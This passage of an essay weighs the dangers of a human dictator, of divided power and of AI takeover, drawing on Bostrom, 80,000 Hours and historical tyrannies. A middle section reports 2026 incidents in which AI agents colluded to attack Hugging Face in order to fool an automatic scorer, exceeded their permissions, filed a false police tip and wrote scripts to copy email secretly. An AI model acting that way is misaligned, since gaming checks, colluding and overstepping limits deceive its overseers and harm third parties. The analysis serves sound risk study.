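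One reader replied that if a model plays a kind character in every situation, the kindness is no longer an act. That is reasonable for situations where people have observed the model, but no model has ruled the world. Researchers could try to convince a model that it had taken over and watch what it did, but a capable model might recognise the test.

Another objection was that AI would be more likely than people to kill everyone. Training has often produced goals that nobody intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers in the pictures. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, since most of what people want, including love, admiration and even fear, has to come from other people. A critic answered that nobody has yet been able to do without other people. Hitler needed millions of Germans to fight and work for him. A dictator who could replace them with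 machines, and who preferred the company of AI, might keep very few people alive.

Even a few survivors could matter, because they might one day recover their freedom. A human ruler can also die or change his mind. But he could ask his AI how to make his power permanent, and might find a way to stop ageing. That makes recovery less likely, but it would still be possible under some human rulers, and it is impossible after extinction. One reader, however, thought extinction would be better than rule by someone who wanted to inflict severe suffering.

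One reader suggested that AI might have an advantage over any human ruler. If developers stopped training a system before giving it authority, holding office could not gradually corrupt it in the way Acton feared. The reader did not extend this argument to AI that keeps learning.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Davidson based his favourable view of models on those available in early 2025. By 2026 companies were giving AI agents longer tasks with less supervision, and some agents broke the rules they were given.

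The best evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of them impossible to solve in the permitted way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were looking for information that would help them trick the program they thought would mark their work.

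In their reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. A reader of the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

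These agents may not be typical. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. A research model that the company did not intend to release carried out about 95 per cent of the activity. The investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI to read most of the records.

They also differed in emphasis. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, noted that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought the agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had tried. One commenter suggested a simpler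 explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task and found secrecy useful.

There were other incidents:

- Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took unauthorised actions in tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that one attempted to trick a person into running malicious code.
- In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*.
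- In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company suspected a side effect of training the model to resist hidden instructions, but was not certain.

Human mistakes explain part of this. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an article by an employee of a security company, points out that in some cases testers had left a route to the internet open after telling the models they were in a simulation. A model that attacks a real company while believing it is simulated has not shown bad values. But this does not excuse agents that called the attack on Hugging Face unethical in their own reasoning.

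The incidents weaken the premise that models are well behaved, and they fit Davidson's worry about training that rewards finished tasks. They don't show sadism or a desire for revenge, so they don't undermine his point about cruelty. He also treats respect for limits as partly separate from good values, and the agents mainly failed to respect limits. So their conduct is stronger evidence that AI might take over than of how bad its rule would be. Still, if an AI does something it recognises as wrong, people have little reason to trust its values once nobody can stop it.

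### The case for a single authority

If AI takeover is a serious danger, leaving many rivals free to develop AI may be dangerous too. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally for stronger central power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

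Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, some metal and some glass are enough. Governments there could not keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would discover it. After losing a few cities, governments might ban glass and search people's homes, and even that might fail.

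Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing terrible acts, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

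Ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose one person in ten million would use an easily made weapon of this kind. In a world of 8.2 billion, that is 820 people. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would miss about eight. To have an even chance of stopping all 820, the police would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one.

80,000 Hours describes further benefits of concentrated power. Great powers could not fight one another if one country held all the power, and a sole AI developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety. Fewer people would have access to dangerous technology. The unilateralist's curse would also disappear, since nobody else could act alone.

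These arguments are serious, but acting on them does not require a dictator. Many governments could agree to inspect one another, as they might for nuclear weapons. Narrower measures could deal with some dangers. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for laboratories, which would then not need their own machines. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also counts institutions and ideologies as technologies, so a surveillance system that made tyranny permanent could itself be a black ball.

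A single authority would not necessarily end war either. The An Lushan rebellion took place inside one empire. An obedient AI army might make rebellion hopeless, but it would also leave people with no defence against its commander.

### The struggle for control and the mistakes that follow

Someone would first have to win control. 80,000 Hours warns that the prospect of one side gaining all the power could make everyone more willing to take risks. A government that expected to lose its independence forever might attack while it still could, even if that meant nuclear war.

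Suppose that a single world authority would eliminate the 0.24 per cent yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe that the experts' median forecast implies, but that the struggle to create it had a 10 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe. It would take about 44 years of safety to offset the risk of the struggle, or about 120 years if that risk were 25 per cent. Over several centuries, creating the authority could still be worthwhile, but only if it did no comparable harm itself.

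It might do such harm by mistake. During China's famine, the rest of the world was not following Mao's farm policy, and in 1961 China could buy millions of tonnes of grain from Canada and Australia. Even the lowest estimate of the deaths comes to about 2.5 per cent of China's population. In a worldwide famine, the same share of the world's 3 billion people would have been about 75 million, and there would have been no other country to buy food from. Similarly, Vietnam invaded Cambodia and removed the Khmer Rouge from power, but no outside country could have stopped a worldwide Khmer Rouge.

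Some mistakes are harder to see because they are moral. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. The Romans kept slaves, and few of them thought slavery should end. A well-meaning Roman ruler of the whole world might have treated slaves more gently but still preserved slavery forever.

### Whether a secure ruler would be kind

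Both Davidson and 80,000 Hours consider whether a ruler might behave better once nobody could remove him. Dictators jail critics and torture suspected plotters partly because they fear losing power, and a ruler with no rivals would have no such reason to hurt anyone. He could also afford to be generous. Giving each of 8.2 billion people $20,000 a year would cost $164 trillion, more than the world now produces. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, these payments would cost less than 2 per cent of output, so even a rather selfish ruler might pay for them.

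Some of the historical evidence supports this. The link between guerrilla wars and massacres suggests that fear of defeat causes much mass killing. In 43 BC, when the future Roman emperor Augustus was still competing for power, he and his allies published lists of enemies, including hundreds of senators, whom anyone could kill for a reward. After defeating his last rival, he ruled for more than forty years with far less bloodshed in Rome, though his armies continued to conquer people abroad.

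Stalin is an example on the other side. He had defeated every organised opponent by the early 1930s, yet his police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Historians disagree about how much he feared that hidden enemies would help a foreign invader. If he did fear this, he overestimated the danger, and a future ruler could make the same mistake.

Ideological killing does not depend on such fears. German Jews did not threaten Hitler's hold on office, and murdering Europe's Jews used trains and killed workers that Germany needed for the war. Harff's study also linked mass murder to rulers whose ideology excluded some group. Making such rulers secure would not change their beliefs, and it would remove the practical problems that slowed them down.

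A ruler may also act out of spite even with nothing left to gain. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. According to Albert Speer, Hitler said there was no need to preserve what the German people would require to survive. Speer and many local officials avoided carrying out the order, but a secure ruler with obedient AI would not depend on people like them.

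A ruler can have plenty of money and still give little of it away. Oil made the ruling family of Equatorial Guinea extremely rich from the 1990s, but much of the population remained poor. The case is not a perfect test, because the family still has to worry about coups.

A ruler whose hold on office was secure would probably use less repression to keep it. But security would not reliably prevent cruelty driven by ideology or spite, which motivated some of the worst killing in the historical record. No ruler has ever been as secure as advanced AI might make one, so the claim that such a ruler would be kind is mostly conjecture.

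### The three outcomes compared

Some of the same measures help prevent both human and AI takeovers, so people can work against both without first deciding which would be worse. Audits can reveal whether a person or an AI has tampered with a system's goals, and better security makes it harder for a thief to steal a powerful model or for the model to escape. A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover, because anyone who used AI to conquer the world would depend on it and might later lose control of it.

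| Outcome | War | Tyranny | Accidents | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or small group in control | Conjecture: no war between states afterwards, but a dangerous struggle first and perhaps civil war | Evidence from single countries: some rulers with few checks have killed millions | Evidence from single countries: large mistakes can continue for years | Conjecture: a ruler's death might allow change, unless AI preserves his policies |
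| Power divided among rival states and companies | Evidence: wars continue and a few become enormous, but nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 | Evidence: many countries have been tyrannies, but never all of them at once | Evidence: nuclear close calls, secret programmes and the AI incidents of 2026 | Evidence: countries have recovered from world wars and dictatorships, though not from anything that killed most of humanity |
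| AI systems that no human controls | Conjecture: AI might fight people, or rival AI systems might fight one another | Conjecture: less sadism than under some human rulers, but people would have no say | Conjecture: fewer careless errors, but goals that nobody intended | Conjecture: probably permanent, and certainly so if people died out |
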